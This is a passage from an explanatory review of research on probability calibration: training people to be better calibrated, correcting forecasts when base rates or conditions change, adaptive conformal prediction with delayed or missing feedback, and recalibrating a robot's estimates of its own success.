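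Bornstein and Zickafoose (1999), whose work Babadimas and colleagues also describe, tried a bigger change of topic, training people on general-knowledge questions and then testing their eyewitness memory. The training reduced overconfidence about what people had seen, but it did not improve their calibration or resolution. This is possible because overconfidence is an average, so probabilities that have become too low can cancel out others that are still too high.

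Babadimas and colleagues tested transfer to a new topic more directly, with 54 current and recent students at a petroleum engineering school in Adelaide. Everyone first gave 80% ranges for 30 general-knowledge quantities, such as the number of countries the Nile crosses. The researchers then sent 27 of them a report on their results. The report contained a calibration curve, a plot of each range against the true answer, and advice on improving, including giving wider ranges. The other 27 received no report. Both groups then answered 20 new general-knowledge questions and 20 questions about petroleum engineering.

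On general knowledge, the trained students' ranges contained the true value 42% of the time before the report and 59% afterwards, still far below 80%. On the petroleum questions, their ranges contained it 50% of the time, but the untrained students did just as well, so the comparison between the groups shows no transfer. Babadimas and colleagues draw no firm conclusion, because the untrained students' scores did not differ significantly between the three tests. This suggests that the petroleum questions were not easier, in which case about half of the trained students' improvement may have carried over. The comparison between the groups is still fairer, since both answered the same questions.

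However, 72% of the untrained group had already learned about calibration, mostly in a course, compared with 40% of the trained group. If the course used examples from petroleum engineering, it could have helped the untrained group on these questions. The researchers also moved two people who failed a quiz on the report into the untrained group, which left 25 trained students and 29 untrained. With so few students, the study could easily have missed a small benefit.

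Babadimas and colleagues suggest that the students did not realize that a lesson from general knowledge questions also applied to engineering. That would be a little surprising, because all three tests asked for 80% ranges in the same format, and the students received the links to the last two together. Perhaps they saw the connection but trusted their judgment more in their own field. A trainer could test this by telling a randomly chosen half of the learners that the advice applies to both topics. If that half then widened their engineering ranges more than the other half, the lesson probably failed to carry over because students missed the connection.

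### New response formats

In Kelly and Mandel's *The effect of calibration training on the calibration of intelligence analysts' judgments* (2024), 70 Canadian intelligence analysts took a commercial online course lasting three to four hours. They answered general-knowledge questions, some of which asked whether a statement was true or false and how confident they were in their answer, from 50% to 100%. For questions about quantities, they gave a range that they were 90% sure contained the true value. After each of six tests, they saw the correct answers and a summary of their calibration.

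The course also taught two techniques. In the equivalent bet, an analyst imagines choosing between winning $1,000 if her answer is right and spinning a wheel that pays $1,000 with a probability equal to her stated confidence. She should lower her confidence if she prefers the wheel and raise it if she prefers to bet on her answer. In a premortem, she assumes her answer is wrong, thinks of reasons why, and adjusts her estimate.

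The analysts answered 20 questions about the populations of large cities in each format, once about a week before the course and again shortly after it. The experiment shows whether people who improve in one format also improve in the other. It doesn't test transfer to an unfamiliar format, because the analysts had practised both.

Before the course, the analysts' ranges were much too narrow. Kelly and Mandel's averages and test statistics imply that the 90% ranges contained the true population roughly 40% of the time before the course and 75% afterwards. On the true-or-false questions, the course increased the analysts' underconfidence from about 10 percentage points to about 15. Their accuracy fell from 80% to 76%, which alone would have reduced their underconfidence, so their average confidence must have fallen by about nine points.

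The experiment had no control group, so some of the change could have come from taking the test twice. Practice alone is unlikely to explain such a large improvement in the ranges, especially as the analysts received no feedback on the city questions. The change on the true-or-false questions was much smaller and is easier to doubt. Kelly and Mandel used another group's results to match the difficulty of the questions before and after, but with only 20 questions in each set, one set could still have been easier for these analysts.

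The analysts' gains on ranges were almost uncorrelated with their gains on true-or-false questions (correlation −0.06). Kelly and Mandel consider this evidence against a general improvement in the analysts' ability to judge their own knowledge, since such an improvement should have helped in both formats. They add that it fits earlier work, including an unpublished 1985 manuscript by Keren, showing that calibration skill does not easily carry over from one judgment task to another.

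The correlation is weak evidence because 20 questions measure an individual's gain poorly. Chance alone would make an analyst's accuracy differ between two such sets by about 13 points (one standard error), and this noise would hide a real connection between the gains. With only 70 people, the true correlation could also plausibly be anywhere from about −0.3 to 0.2. If the course had simply made everyone less confident, some analysts' confidence would probably have fallen more than others', and it should have done so in both formats. But the changes in over- and underconfidence were also uncorrelated between the two formats (−0.10).

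The opposite results in the two formats are more informative. Widening a range and lowering a percentage both express less confidence. If the course taught the analysts to be less sure of everything, it would help where they had been overconfident and do harm where they had been underconfident, which is what happened. The course would have looked very effective if Kelly and Mandel had used only ranges, and harmful if they had used only true-or-false questions.

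Much of the course pushed in this direction. It warned more often about overconfidence than about underconfidence, told people to start with extremely wide ranges, and had them imagine being wrong but not being right. A more balanced course might have had a different effect.

If the course also lowers analysts' confidence at work, it could make forecasts that are already too cautious even less informative. Mandel and Barnes found that Canadian analysts were underconfident in more than 2,000 intelligence forecasts, and Kelly and Mandel note that such forecasts resemble true-or-false questions more than ranges.

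### Lower confidence or better monitoring

Training could reduce overconfidence in two ways. People might lower their confidence on every question, or they might get better at telling which answers they know. If the test is as hard as the training, either change can make the average stated probability match the share of correct answers. Their effects differ when the test is harder or easier than the training.

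Suppose a trainee is right only 65% of the time when she says she is 80% sure. She sees the gap in her calibration table and learns to subtract 15 points. On similar questions she now says 65% and is perfectly calibrated. Then she gets an easier set, on which the answers she would have given 80% before training are right 85% of the time. She now gives them 65%, which is 20 points too low, whereas without training she would have been only five points too low.

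| | Hard set (65% right) | Easy set (85% right) |
|---|---|---|
| Stated before training | 80% | 80% |
| Error before training | 15 points too high | 5 points too low |
| Stated after training | 65% | 65% |
| Error after training | none | 20 points too low |

The calibration term of the Brier score squares these errors. Training reduces this term from 0.0225 to zero on the hard set but raises it from 0.0025 to 0.04 on the easy set. If her work contains equal numbers of hard and easy questions, training raises the average term from 0.0125 to 0.02. She benefits only if more than about 63% of these answers come from hard questions.

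A trainee who had learned to monitor her knowledge would lower her confidence more for some answers than for others. For example, she might notice that she is often wrong when she recognizes a city's name but knows nothing else about it, and give lower probabilities only for those answers. The easier set would have fewer such answers, so her confidence would rise with her accuracy.

Lichtenstein and Fischhoff collected the most useful data on whether training carries over when they tested three groups on 500 two-choice questions. Twelve people had no training. Fifteen had taken part in the earlier training experiments three months to a year before. The other eight were calibration researchers, including Lichtenstein and Fischhoff. The questions asked which of two places had more people, which of two cities was farther from a third, or which of two events happened first.

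Each question involved two numbers, such as the populations of Las Vegas and Miami, and the researchers called a question easy if the larger number was more than about 1.84 times the smaller. Setting the difficulty in advance avoids the common mistake of calling questions easy because people got them right. Some of those right answers are lucky guesses, which make people look more underconfident on easy questions than they are.

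The training initially appeared to have a lasting benefit. The trained group's calibration error was 0.0055, compared with 0.0118 for the untrained group. These figures correspond to typical gaps between confidence and accuracy of about 7 and 11 percentage points. When trained people said they were certain, they were right 96% of the time, compared with 85% for untrained people.

But the trained people were no better at adjusting their confidence to the difficulty of the questions. Lichtenstein and Fischhoff measured how much average confidence and accuracy each rose from hard questions to easy ones, then divided the rise in confidence by the rise in accuracy. The ratio is 1 for someone whose confidence rises as much as her accuracy, and 0 for someone who is equally confident on hard and easy questions. It averaged 0.37 in the untrained group and 0.30 in the trained group, a difference that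 could be due to chance. The calibration researchers averaged 0.60.

Lichtenstein and Fischhoff also estimated how hard a test would have to be for each group to be neither over- nor underconfident. The untrained group would need a test on which it got about 78% right, the trained group 63%, and the researchers 58%. These figures and the ratios give a rough estimate of each group's confidence on other tests:

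average confidence = matching accuracy + ratio × (accuracy − matching accuracy)

The matching accuracy is the accuracy at which the group's confidence equals its accuracy. For trained people who get 80% of a test right, the estimated confidence is 63 + 0.30 × (80 − 63), or about 68%.

| Answers right | Untrained confidence | Trained confidence | Calibration researchers' confidence |
|---|---|---|---|
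| 60% | 71% | 62% | 59% |
| 70% | 75% | 65% | 65% |
| 80% | 79% | 68% | 71% |

The trained group's confidence is about 10 points lower than the untrained group's at every level. Where people get 60% right, this nearly eliminates their overconfidence. Where they get 80% right, untrained people would have been almost perfectly calibrated, while trained people are 12 points underconfident. A general lowering of confidence would produce a very similar pattern.

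The trained group got about 67% of the answers right on this test, as they had in their last round of training. Lichtenstein and Fischhoff warn that the group may just have been lucky to get a test of similar difficulty.

People were not randomly assigned to the groups, which limits the comparison. The trained people had agreed to come back, while the untrained people had answered a job listing. The trained group and the researchers were also asked to be as well calibrated as possible, and the untrained group was not. These differences could account for part of the 10-point gap, but they are no reason to think that training had improved monitoring.

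The calibration researchers' higher ratio suggests that better monitoring is possible. It doesn't show that learning about calibration improved their monitoring, because nobody had tested them before they took up the subject. They also knew more of the answers, getting 75% right. All eight were underconfident, which Lichtenstein and Fischhoff attribute to the researchers' determination to avoid the overconfidence they had seen in others.

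Monitoring may be hard to teach because learners can judge a question's difficulty only by how sure they feel of the answer. When trained people said 50% on easy questions, meaning that they were just guessing, they were right 58.5% of the time, so they knew more than they realized. They could use a calibration table to correct their answer to 58% on such questions, but only if they could recognize the questions as easy.

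### The case for broader transfer

The Good Judgment Project, in which volunteers gave probabilities for geopolitical events, offers some evidence that training helps outside the laboratory. Kelly and Mandel report that Moore and colleagues (2017) found that training which included performance feedback was associated with better calibration. World events don't repeat exactly, so the forecasters had to apply what they had learned to new questions, often on new subjects.

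But these forecasters were making the kind of judgment that the training was meant to improve, so the result doesn't show that practice on trivia would help someone forecast an election, or that practice on elections would help her estimate construction costs. Their calibration also improved because they became less overconfident, which could happen if they just lowered their confidence in general. To find out whether they had become better at monitoring, an investigator would need to check whether the training also raised their confidence on questions where it had been too low.

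Carpenter, Sherman and colleagues (2019), in *Domain-General Enhancements of Metacognitive Ability Through Adaptive Training*, report that training on one task carried over to a very different one, and that confidence went up. The 61 people in the analysis completed ten online sessions. In the first and last, they judged which of two images had brighter lines and, in a memory task, which of two images they had seen before. After each choice, they rated their confidence from 1 (very low) to 4 (very high). The eight sessions in between contained only the brightness task, with 270 choices each.

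Participants received points after every 27 choices in these training sessions. For one group of 29 people, the points depended on how well confidence matched accuracy, measured by one minus the Brier score. For the other group of 32, they depended on how difficult a brightness task each person could manage. Both groups had the same practice and similar rewards, so this is a better comparison than the one in Kelly and Mandel's experiment.

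The group rewarded for calibration improved, while the other group got slightly worse. The improvement carried over between words and shapes, and to the memory task, for which nobody had received feedback. People with the poorest calibration at the start gained the most. Carpenter and colleagues conclude that training may improve a general ability to judge one's own performance.

A general shift in confidence could explain much of this transfer. The scoring treated the four ratings as probabilities of 0%, 33%, 67% and 100%, and the software adjusted the difficulty of nearly all the tasks so that people got about 75% right. At that accuracy, someone who switched from always choosing 2 to always choosing 3 would improve their average Brier score from 0.36 to 0.19 without getting any better at telling right answers from wrong ones. Because the tasks were about equally difficult, choosing higher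 ratings would help on all of them. Transfer to the memory task therefore isn't enough to show that people had learned to monitor their knowledge.

Carpenter and colleagues knew that higher ratings could improve the score, so they also measured metacognitive efficiency, which is how well a person's confidence separates her right answers from her wrong ones, given how good she is at the task. It is similar to resolution, but it corrects for how a task's difficulty affects how easy it is to tell right answers from wrong ones. Efficiency rose in the group rewarded for calibration. Their simulations suggested that higher ratings alone would have lowered it, so they concluded that monitoring had improved. It was unclear whether the gain in efficiency carried over to memory.

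Rouy, de Gardelle and colleagues (2022), in *Metacognitive Improvement*, dispute even the gain on the trained task. Efficiency and confidence both jumped between the first and second sessions, but from the second session to the last, the group rewarded for calibration did not improve significantly more than the control group. A skill learned through practice would normally improve over the training sessions, so the researchers looked for something else that had changed at the start of the second session.

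Rouy and colleagues found two changes after the first session. The first session offered no rewards for performance, and earlier research had linked rewards to higher confidence. The meaning of the ratings also changed. People choosing between two images have a 50% chance of being right even if they guess, so in the first session a rating of 1 would naturally mean a guess. From the second session on, the scoring treated a 1 as certainty of being wrong, so someone who was guessing would do better to choose 2 or 3. Rouy and colleagues argue that a shift to higher ratings can raise measured efficiency, perhaps because people find it easier to use two ratings consistently than four.

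They then repeated the training, giving rewards in every session and always counting the four ratings as 50%, 67%, 83% and 100%. Metacognitive efficiency did not improve compared with Carpenter and colleagues' original control group. The result was about six times as likely if the training had no effect as if it had one.

Only 18 of the 69 people who began this replication were included in the analysis. The sample was small because the researchers had decided in advance to stop once the evidence was strong enough in either direction, and their first check met that standard. They had no new control group, and efficiency may already have been too high in the first session to rise much. The replication casts serious doubt on the claim that training improved monitoring, but it doesn't rule out a smaller effect.

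Rouy and colleagues acknowledge that a general adjustment of confidence can be useful, for example when people share their confidence to reach a joint decision. Such an adjustment can also carry over to other tasks, as it may have in Carpenter and colleagues' experiment. This transfer helps only when the new task calls for a change in the same direction.

### A test to separate the explanations

An experiment can distinguish a general shift in confidence from better monitoring only if the test questions differ in difficulty from the training questions. Kelly and Mandel suggest varying the difficulty systematically. Lichtenstein and Fischhoff's questions suit this because an investigator can set their difficulty in advance through the ratio between the two numbers.

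The investigator would randomly assign people to four groups. One group would get no training. The other three would practise on hard questions, easy questions or a mixture, then receive calibration tables and a short discussion. Everyone would then answer the same new questions, with hard and easy ones unlabelled and in random order. If all the easy questions came together, people might notice the change and adjust their general level of confidence, which would look like better monitoring.

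Suppose people get 60% of the hard questions right and 85% of the easy ones, and that without training their average confidence is 72% on the hard questions and 80% on the easy ones. The table shows what each explanation predicts if training works perfectly on the practice questions. The last column is Lichtenstein and Fischhoff's ratio.

| Training and its effect | Confidence on hard questions | Confidence on easy questions | Ratio |
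|---|---|---|---|
| No training | 72% | 80% | 0.32 |
| Hard questions, general shift | 60% | 68% | 0.32 |
| Easy questions, general shift | 77% | 85% | 0.32 |
| Any training, perfect monitoring | 60% | 85% | 1.00 |

If training only shifts confidence, people who practised on hard questions will become 17 points underconfident on easy ones, and people who practised on easy questions will become 17 points overconfident on hard ones. If training improves monitoring, confidence will fall on hard questions and rise on easy ones, and the ratio will increase. Real results would probably fall in between, so the ratio is more useful than simply choosing one explanation.

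Monitoring is most likely to improve in the mixed group, because people who practise only on hard questions have little opportunity to learn how these differ from easy ones. The mixed group's feedback should have separate tables for hard and easy questions, with a few examples of each, so that learners can look for signs of difficulty. If the ratio rises only in this group, training can improve monitoring, but the usual single table is not enough.

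Lichtenstein and Fischhoff's untrained people had ratios from 0.04 to 0.68, which suggests a standard deviation of about 0.2. With that much variation, the experiment would need about 28 people in each group to have an 80% chance of detecting an increase of 0.15. Each person should answer about 250 questions of each difficulty, as theirs did, because shorter tests would make the individual ratios less precise. The investigator should also check that the groups answered similar shares of the questions correctly, since a group that had learned more about cities would find the same questions easier.

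The same people could then answer hard and easy questions on a topic that nobody had practised. If the ratio rose only on the practised topic, the learners would have found signs of difficulty that work only for that topic. An increase on both topics would be the best evidence so far that calibration training can teach people to judge how much they know.

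## Keeping probabilities calibrated when conditions change

The US Climate Prediction Center publishes seasonal outlooks, which give the chance that a season will be unusually warm, cool, wet or dry in each part of the country. In the 1990s, a season counted as "warm" if it was warmer than about two thirds of the corresponding seasons from 1961 to 1990, so a forecaster with no other information would give it a one-in-three chance. Wilks (2000), in *Diagnostic Verification of the Climate Prediction Center Long-Lead Outlooks, 1995–98*, checked four years of these outlooks and found that they understated the chance of warm and wet weather. Those years were warmer and wetter than the reference period, and the forecasters had evidently not allowed for this.

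In the seasonal outlooks with the shortest lead, about two weeks, the forecasters gave a warm season an average chance of 35%, but 49% of the seasons were warm. They could still tell when a warm season was more likely. According to the line Wilks fitted to the calibration curve, a warm season followed about 30% of the time when they said 25%, and about 67% of the time when they said 45%.

The squared bias adds 0.019 to the calibration error, which is more than the resolution of 0.012. Forecasting 49% every time would therefore have given a better Brier score, though nobody knew that figure in advance.

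Adding 14 points to every forecast would not have fixed the bias, because it varied by season. In winter, the forecasters said 36% on average and 65% of the seasons were warm. In spring, they said 35% and 34% were warm. The extra 14 points would have left the winter forecasts 15 points too low and made the spring ones 15 points too high. Some of this variation may be luck, because the record contains only four winters and a single warm spell can cover much of the country.

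Wilks worked out a recalibration that shifted the forecasts and spread them further apart. He warned that it would look better on the outlooks he had fitted it to than on new ones. He also didn't expect it to work on future outlooks, because the center had already begun to allow for the changing climate.

### What can change

The right correction depends on what has changed. Sometimes only the base rate changes. For example, rain may become rarer while dark clouds still come before the same share of rainy days, and the same share of dry days, as before.

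Sometimes only the mix of cases changes. Dark clouds may become rarer, for example, while rain follows them as often as before. A forecaster who gives the right probability for each kind of evidence doesn't need to adjust, but one who was calibrated only on average does. Suppose a forecaster gives a 70% chance of rain for both coastal and inland storms, when rain follows 60% of the coastal ones and 80% of the inland ones. She is calibrated when the two are equally common, but if three quarters of the storms are coastal, it rains only 65% of the time. Training that simply lowers people's confidence fails for a similar reason when the questions get easier.

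The forecaster can correct for the new mix of storms by counting each coastal storm in her old records one and a half times and each inland storm half a time. Gibbs and Candès (2021), in *Adaptive Conformal Inference Under Distribution Shift*, describe an earlier method that reweights past cases this way. The method works only if the link between evidence and event stays the same and the forecaster knows how the mix has changed, or can estimate the change very accurately.

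The link between dark clouds and rain can also change, so that rain follows dark clouds more or less often than before in a way that a new base rate doesn't explain. Similarly, a new instrument that reads differently from the old one could change the link between its readings and the weather.

### Correcting for a new base rate

Odds make the base-rate correction simple. The odds of an event are its probability divided by the probability that it doesn't happen, so 70% corresponds to odds of 0.7/0.3, or 7 to 3. By Bayes' rule, the odds after seeing the evidence equal the base-rate odds multiplied by the likelihood ratio, which is how many times more common this evidence is before the event than before a non-event. If the evidence keeps its meaning, the likelihood ratio stays the same and only the base-rate odds change. Dividing the new equation by the old one gives

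new odds = old odds × (new base-rate odds ÷ old base-rate odds).

Suppose the base rate falls from 30% to 10%. The base-rate odds fall from 3/7 to 1/9, so every forecast's odds must be multiplied by (1/9) ÷ (3/7) = 7/27, or about 0.26. A 70% forecast has odds of 7/3, which become 7/3 × 7/27 = 49/81, or about 0.60. The adjusted probability is 0.60/1.60, or about 38%.

| Forecast at a 30% base rate | Same evidence at a 10% base rate |
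|---|---|
| 10% | 3% |
| 30% | 10% |
| 50% | 21% |
| 70% | 38% |
| 90% | 70% |

Subtracting the 20-point fall in the base rate from each forecast would be wrong almost everywhere. The 70% forecast would become 50%, which is still 12 points too high, and the 10% forecast would become negative.

With hindsight, the same formula corrects part of the error in the seasonal outlooks. Raising the base rate of warm seasons from 33% to 49% changes a 45% forecast to 61% and a 25% forecast to 39%, while the corresponding frequencies on Wilks's fitted line were 67% and 30%. The correction removes most of the overall bias but leaves the forecasts too close together, because the forecasters had also understated the differences between cases.

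A forecaster may not know the new base rate. *Adjusting the Outputs of a Classifier to New a Priori Probabilities* (Saerens, Latinne and Decaestecker, 2002) shows how to estimate it from new cases whose outcomes are still unknown. The method adjusts all the forecasts to a guessed base rate, uses the average of the adjusted forecasts as the next guess, and repeats until the guess stops changing.

Suppose a calibrated forecaster used to say 70% on a third of days and 10% on the rest, which implies a base rate of 30%. Now she says 70% on only 21% of days, and her unadjusted forecasts average 22%. Adjusting them to a base rate of 22% lowers the average to 18%. Using 18% as the base rate then gives 16%, and if the process is repeated, the average eventually settles at 10%.

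Saerens and colleagues tested the method on artificial data with a neural network trained on equal numbers of two classes. When one class made up only 10% of the new cases, the method estimated its share at 14.7% on average. Adjusting the network's probabilities raised its accuracy from 90.1% to 93.6%, close to the 94.0% it reached when given the true share. The researchers measured accuracy, so these figures don't show how well calibrated the adjusted probabilities were.

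### Why some changes require new outcomes

The estimate of 10% is correct only if dark clouds are still as common on rainy days, and as common on dry days, as they were before. The forecaster would also say 70% on fewer days if dark clouds had become rarer but rain still followed them 70% of the time. The base rate would then be 22%, and her forecasts would need no correction. Without records of whether it rained, her forecasts can't show which change occurred, and so whether 70% should be lowered to 38% or left as it is.

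A few outcomes would usually be enough to tell whether the base rate has fallen or only the mix has changed. Of the next 20 days on which the forecaster would have said 70%, about 14 should be wet if only the mix has changed, and seven or eight if the base rate has fallen. Without outcomes, she has to rely on knowing why conditions changed. A physician who moves from a specialist clinic to general practice has some reason to expect a lower base rate, though the patients may also have milder symptoms.

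If the link between evidence and outcome has changed, no amount of unlabelled evidence can reveal the right correction. Suppose two towns have the same clouds on the same days, but rain now follows dark clouds 40% of the time in one and 90% in the other. Any rule used by a forecaster who sees only clouds will give the same probability in both towns, so it must be wrong in at least one. She can hedge with a figure in between, but she needs rain gauge readings to find out which town she is in.

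### Calibration on any sequence

A forecaster who keeps seeing the outcomes can eventually become calibrated, however the weather changes. Foster and Vohra (1998), in *Asymptotic Calibration*, treat forecasting as a game against an opponent called Nature that chooses the outcomes. A forecaster who follows a fixed rule will fail to become calibrated, because Nature can make it rain whenever the rule gives a chance of rain below 50% and keep it dry otherwise.

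Foster and Vohra proved that a forecaster who can randomise her forecasts can bring her stated probabilities as close as she likes to the observed frequencies. This holds even if an adversary who knows her method and her whole record chooses the weather, as long as the adversary must choose without knowing the result of her next random draw.

A forecaster can stay calibrated when conditions change by randomising between two neighbouring probabilities, one of which has been too low in the past and the other too high. Suppose it has rained on three more days than her 40% forecasts implied and on two fewer than her 50% forecasts implied. Today she says 40% with probability 0.4 and 50% with probability 0.6. Rain would worsen her record at 40% and improve it at 50%, and a dry day would do the reverse. If changes to the larger existing error are given more weight, these probabilities make the expected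 gain and loss nearly cancel whether or not it rains.

Unless some probability is already exactly on target, in which case she states that one, the forecaster can always find two neighboring probabilities where it has rained too often after the lower and too rarely after the higher. It can't have rained too rarely after forecasts of 0% or too often after forecasts of 100%, so the error must change direction somewhere in between. Finer steps between probabilities make the remaining error smaller.

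These methods improve slowly, however. Gupta and Ramdas (2022) prove in *Faster online calibration without randomization* that, in general, the methods' error can't shrink faster than one over the square root of the number of forecasts. Halving it therefore takes about four times as many outcomes. The theorem also concerns error over the whole record, so forecasts that are too low after a change can cancel out forecasts that were too high before it.

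The method uses no knowledge of the weather, so its forecasts may have no more resolution than a constant base-rate forecast.

### Dawid's well-calibrated Bayesian

An older theorem sounds similar but guarantees much less. In *The Well-Calibrated Bayesian*, Dawid (1982) considers a forecaster whose beliefs obey the laws of probability and who learns each outcome before making the next forecast. He proves that, before she starts, she must be certain that she will be calibrated in the long run, both overall and on any set of days picked by a rule that uses only what she knows before each day's outcome.

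Dawid's test is more demanding than ordinary calibration. Foster and Hart (2023) describe a place where it rains every other day and a forecaster always says 50%. She is calibrated overall, but she would fail Dawid's test on the days that follow a dry day, when it always rains. Dawid's theorem, however, describes what the forecaster believes, and the weather may not match her beliefs. Kadane points out in a comment on Dawid's paper that someone who is sure it will rain on every odd-numbered day and never on an even-numbered one has consistent beliefs. Oakes (1985) shows how to construct, for any forecaster with consistent beliefs, a pattern of weather that leaves her miscalibrated, for instance by making the chance of rain 20% after she forecasts 80%.

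One of Dawid's examples shows how slowly a forecaster with consistent beliefs can respond to change. She assumes that the chance of rain is the same every day but doesn't know what it is. If she first considers every value equally likely, then after r wet days out of n she should say (r + 1)/(n + 2). Suppose it rains on 300 of the first 1,000 days, and then the true chance drops to 10%. After another 1,000 days she has seen about 400 wet days out of 2,000, so she says about 20%, still twice the true figure. She has used every outcome correctly under her own assumptions, but they didn't allow for the chance of rain to change.

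Dawid found that recalibrating can contradict a forecaster's own stated beliefs. If it has rained on only 20% of the days when she said 30%, it seems sensible to say 20% the next time she would have said 30%. But she already knows those outcomes when she arrives at 30%, and believes she has taken them into account. Dawid concludes that she should nevertheless treat her beliefs as she would a computer system, and modify or replace them when the record clearly goes against them. He concedes that nothing guarantees the replacement will do better.

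### Adjusting ranges after every outcome

Gibbs and Candès offer a rule that adjusts prediction sets when conditions change and doesn't require knowing why they changed. A prediction set is a range or list of values that should contain the true value a stated share of the time. For example, a forecaster who wants her temperature ranges to miss 10% of the time can make each range wide enough to cover 90% of her past errors. If the weather becomes less predictable, her errors will grow, and ranges based on the old ones will be too narrow and miss too often.

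The rule therefore replaces the fixed 10% with a working error rate, a, and changes it after every outcome:

next a = a + step × (target − miss),

where miss is 1 if the true value fell outside the range and 0 if it fell inside. With a target of 10%, a step of 0.05 and a starting value of 0.10, a miss gives

0.10 + 0.05 × (0.10 − 1) = 0.055.

The next range has to cover 94.5% of past errors, so it is wider. If the first range had contained the true value, the result would have been

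0.10 + 0.05 × (0.10 − 0) = 0.105,

and the next range would have covered 89.5% of past errors, making it slightly narrower. A miss lowers a by 0.045 and a hit raises it by 0.005, so nine hits offset one miss. This is what pushes the long-run miss rate towards 10%.

The proof first shows that a never goes more than one step outside the interval from 0 to 1. If a falls below 0, the rule makes the range infinitely wide, which can't miss, so a rises again. If a goes above 1, the range is empty and must miss, so a falls. Each forecast changes a by the step times the gap between the target and the outcome, so the sum of those gaps is bounded too. With these settings, the miss rate after T forecasts is within 19/T of the target, or 1.9 percentage points after 1,000 forecasts.

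Gibbs and Candès used a much smaller step of 0.005 in their experiments, because large steps make the ranges swing between too wide and too narrow. The smaller step also weakens the guarantee. After 1,000 forecasts, the miss rate is guaranteed only to be within 18 percentage points of the target, though it may be much closer in practice.

The paper tests the rule on county vote totals from the 2020 US presidential election, with about 3,000 counties ordered by time zone to imitate the order in which results arrived on election night. Coverage stayed near the intended 90% with the adjusted error rate, but fell well below it with a fixed rate when the count moved into a new time zone. The paper also reports good results for the volatility of 12 stocks. It shows four of them in detail, chosen because the fixed method had clearly failed on them.

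The guarantee applies only to the average over the whole sequence, so *Unifying Different Theories of Conformal Prediction* (2025) calls it weaker than the usual guarantee. If four days in five are calm and the rest are stormy, ranges that contain the temperature on 95% of calm days and 70% of stormy days will contain it on 90% of days overall. Someone who uses the forecast only in storms would face an error rate of 30%, not the stated 10%. The forecaster could keep a separate working error rate for storms, but would need five times as many days to collect the same number of outcomes.

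### Late, missing and selective outcomes

The rule assumes that each outcome arrives before the next update, and Gibbs and Candès left delays as an open problem. El Halabi and Brandt (2026), in *Adaptive Conformal Inference Under Delayed Feedback*, study forecasts whose outcomes arrive a fixed number of steps late. With a delay of five days, the outcome of Monday's forecast first affects Saturday's forecast. The updates therefore split into five separate sequences, each with a fifth of the data. In the example above, the guarantee after 1,000 forecasts widens from 1.9 points to 9.5.

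The longest seasonal outlooks cover a three-month season that starts more than a year after the forecast, so forecasters wait about 15 months to learn the outcome. Four years would allow only about three rounds of correction.

The harm from a delay also depends on how long a change lasts. If unusual conditions persist for ten years, a 15-month-old error is still informative, but if they last six months, the correction comes after they have ended. El Halabi and Brandt compare the delay with the time over which past errors remain informative. The ratio of the two largely explained how well the ranges performed in simulations where the link between successive errors faded steadily. It was a poorer guide when conditions jumped between distinct states.

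*Online Conformal Prediction for Non-Exchangeable Panel Data* (2026) extends similar guarantees to delays that vary up to a fixed limit, but discards any outcome that arrives later. Outcomes can also go missing because nobody has the capacity to follow every pending forecast. *Capacity-Constrained Delayed Feedback for Online Conformal Risk Control* (2026) addresses this problem by choosing which forecasts to track and for how long.

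Missing outcomes do the most harm when hits and misses are not equally likely to go missing. Suppose someone records every hit but only half of the misses, and the rule updates only on recorded outcomes. The rule will bring the recorded miss rate to 10%, but the true miss rate will be about 18%. More data recorded the same way won't help, because the rule is working properly and the error comes from the biased record.

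Some forecasters see outcomes only for the actions they take, like the physicians who X-rayed only some of their patients. Similarly, a robot that declines a task never learns whether it would have succeeded. *Online Conformal Prediction with Adversarial Semi-bandit Feedback via Regret Minimization* (2026) considers a related case, in which a system learns the right answer only if that answer was in its prediction set. According to the paper, earlier methods for such partial feedback assumed that cases were drawn independently from an unchanging source, so they offer no protection when conditions change.

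Skalse, Pona and colleagues (2026), in *Online Conformal Prediction Beyond Feedback*, go further and assume that a system never learns the outcome of any prediction it issues. In each round, it can either issue a prediction set or ask for the right answer. They prove that it can still come close to a chosen coverage on average if it chooses at random when to ask. Over 1,000 rounds, their method asks in about 100 of them. Halving the guaranteed limit on the shortfall in coverage takes eight times as many rounds.

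Random choice matters because it doesn't depend on which cases look worrying. The physician who X-rayed 30 patients out of 100 found seven cases of pneumonia and missed three among the 70 she sent home. If she also X-rayed a random ten of those 70, she could count each case she found there as seven. She would learn little from one group of 100 patients, since she would most likely find no cases among the ten. After ten groups, or 1,000 patients, she would have found about four extra cases, representing about 30. She would then estimate the pneumonia rate at about 10%, give or take 1.5 percentage points, instead of the 23% in her original records. This would require X-raying 100 patients she would otherwise have sent home.

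## Training a robot to predict its own success

A robot that attempts a task hundreds of times can build the same kind of record as a weather forecaster, with a stated probability and an outcome for each attempt. Engineers can use that record to improve the robot's self-assessment in five steps.

1. Define success before the first attempt. In a simulator, an attempt may count as a failure if the robot hasn't finished by a time limit. On a real table, someone has to decide in advance whether a crookedly folded towel counts.
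2. Have the robot state a probability. An estimate before the first movement leaves the most time to prevent an accident, while one made during the attempt can draw on more evidence.
3. Record the outcome of every attempt. If a person interrupts one, the record should say so, because nobody knows how it would have ended.
4. Use part of the record to fit a correction, train a separate predictor or retrain the robot's policy, which is the program that chooses its movements.
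5. Test the result on attempts that played no part in step 4.

Errors in step 3 affect every later step. *Skill-Space Shooting for Autonomous Robot Policy Improvement* (2026) describes a system that judges whether it has completed a task, with 90% to 95% accuracy. If a robot succeeds on 95% of its attempts but misjudges 10% of both its successes and its failures, it will record 0.95 × 0.9 + 0.05 × 0.1, or 86%, of its attempts as successes. A correction based on that record will make the robot underconfident.

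The robot's outcome feedback is the success or failure label for each attempt, and its performance feedback is a calibration table made from those labels. This difference matters less for robots than for people, because software can store every probability and outcome and compute the table at any time. Environmental feedback corresponds to new information about the task, such as a sensor reading that predicts which grasps will slip.

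### Recalibrating the robot's confidence

The simplest correction is a recalibration map fitted to the robot's record. Suppose a robot predicts a 90% chance of success before each of 100 grasps, and 70 succeed. The map changes 90% to 70%. If 70 of the next 100 grasps also succeed, the Brier score will improve from 0.7 × 0.1² + 0.3 × 0.9² = 0.25 to 0.7 × 0.3² + 0.3 × 0.7² = 0.21.

The map removes a calibration error of 0.04, but it adds no resolution. The robot now predicts a 70% chance of success for every grasp, good or bad, where it used to predict 90%. A map that turns 90% into 70% and 80% into 55% also keeps the grasps in the same order, so a bad grasp that was ranked above a good one stays above it.

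To do that, the robot needs more information. Suppose a camera shows whether the mug's handle faces the gripper, and the 100 grasps divide like this:

| Handle | Grasps | Successes | New stated probability |
|---|---|---|---|
| Facing the gripper | 60 | 54 | 90% |
| Facing away | 40 | 16 | 40% |

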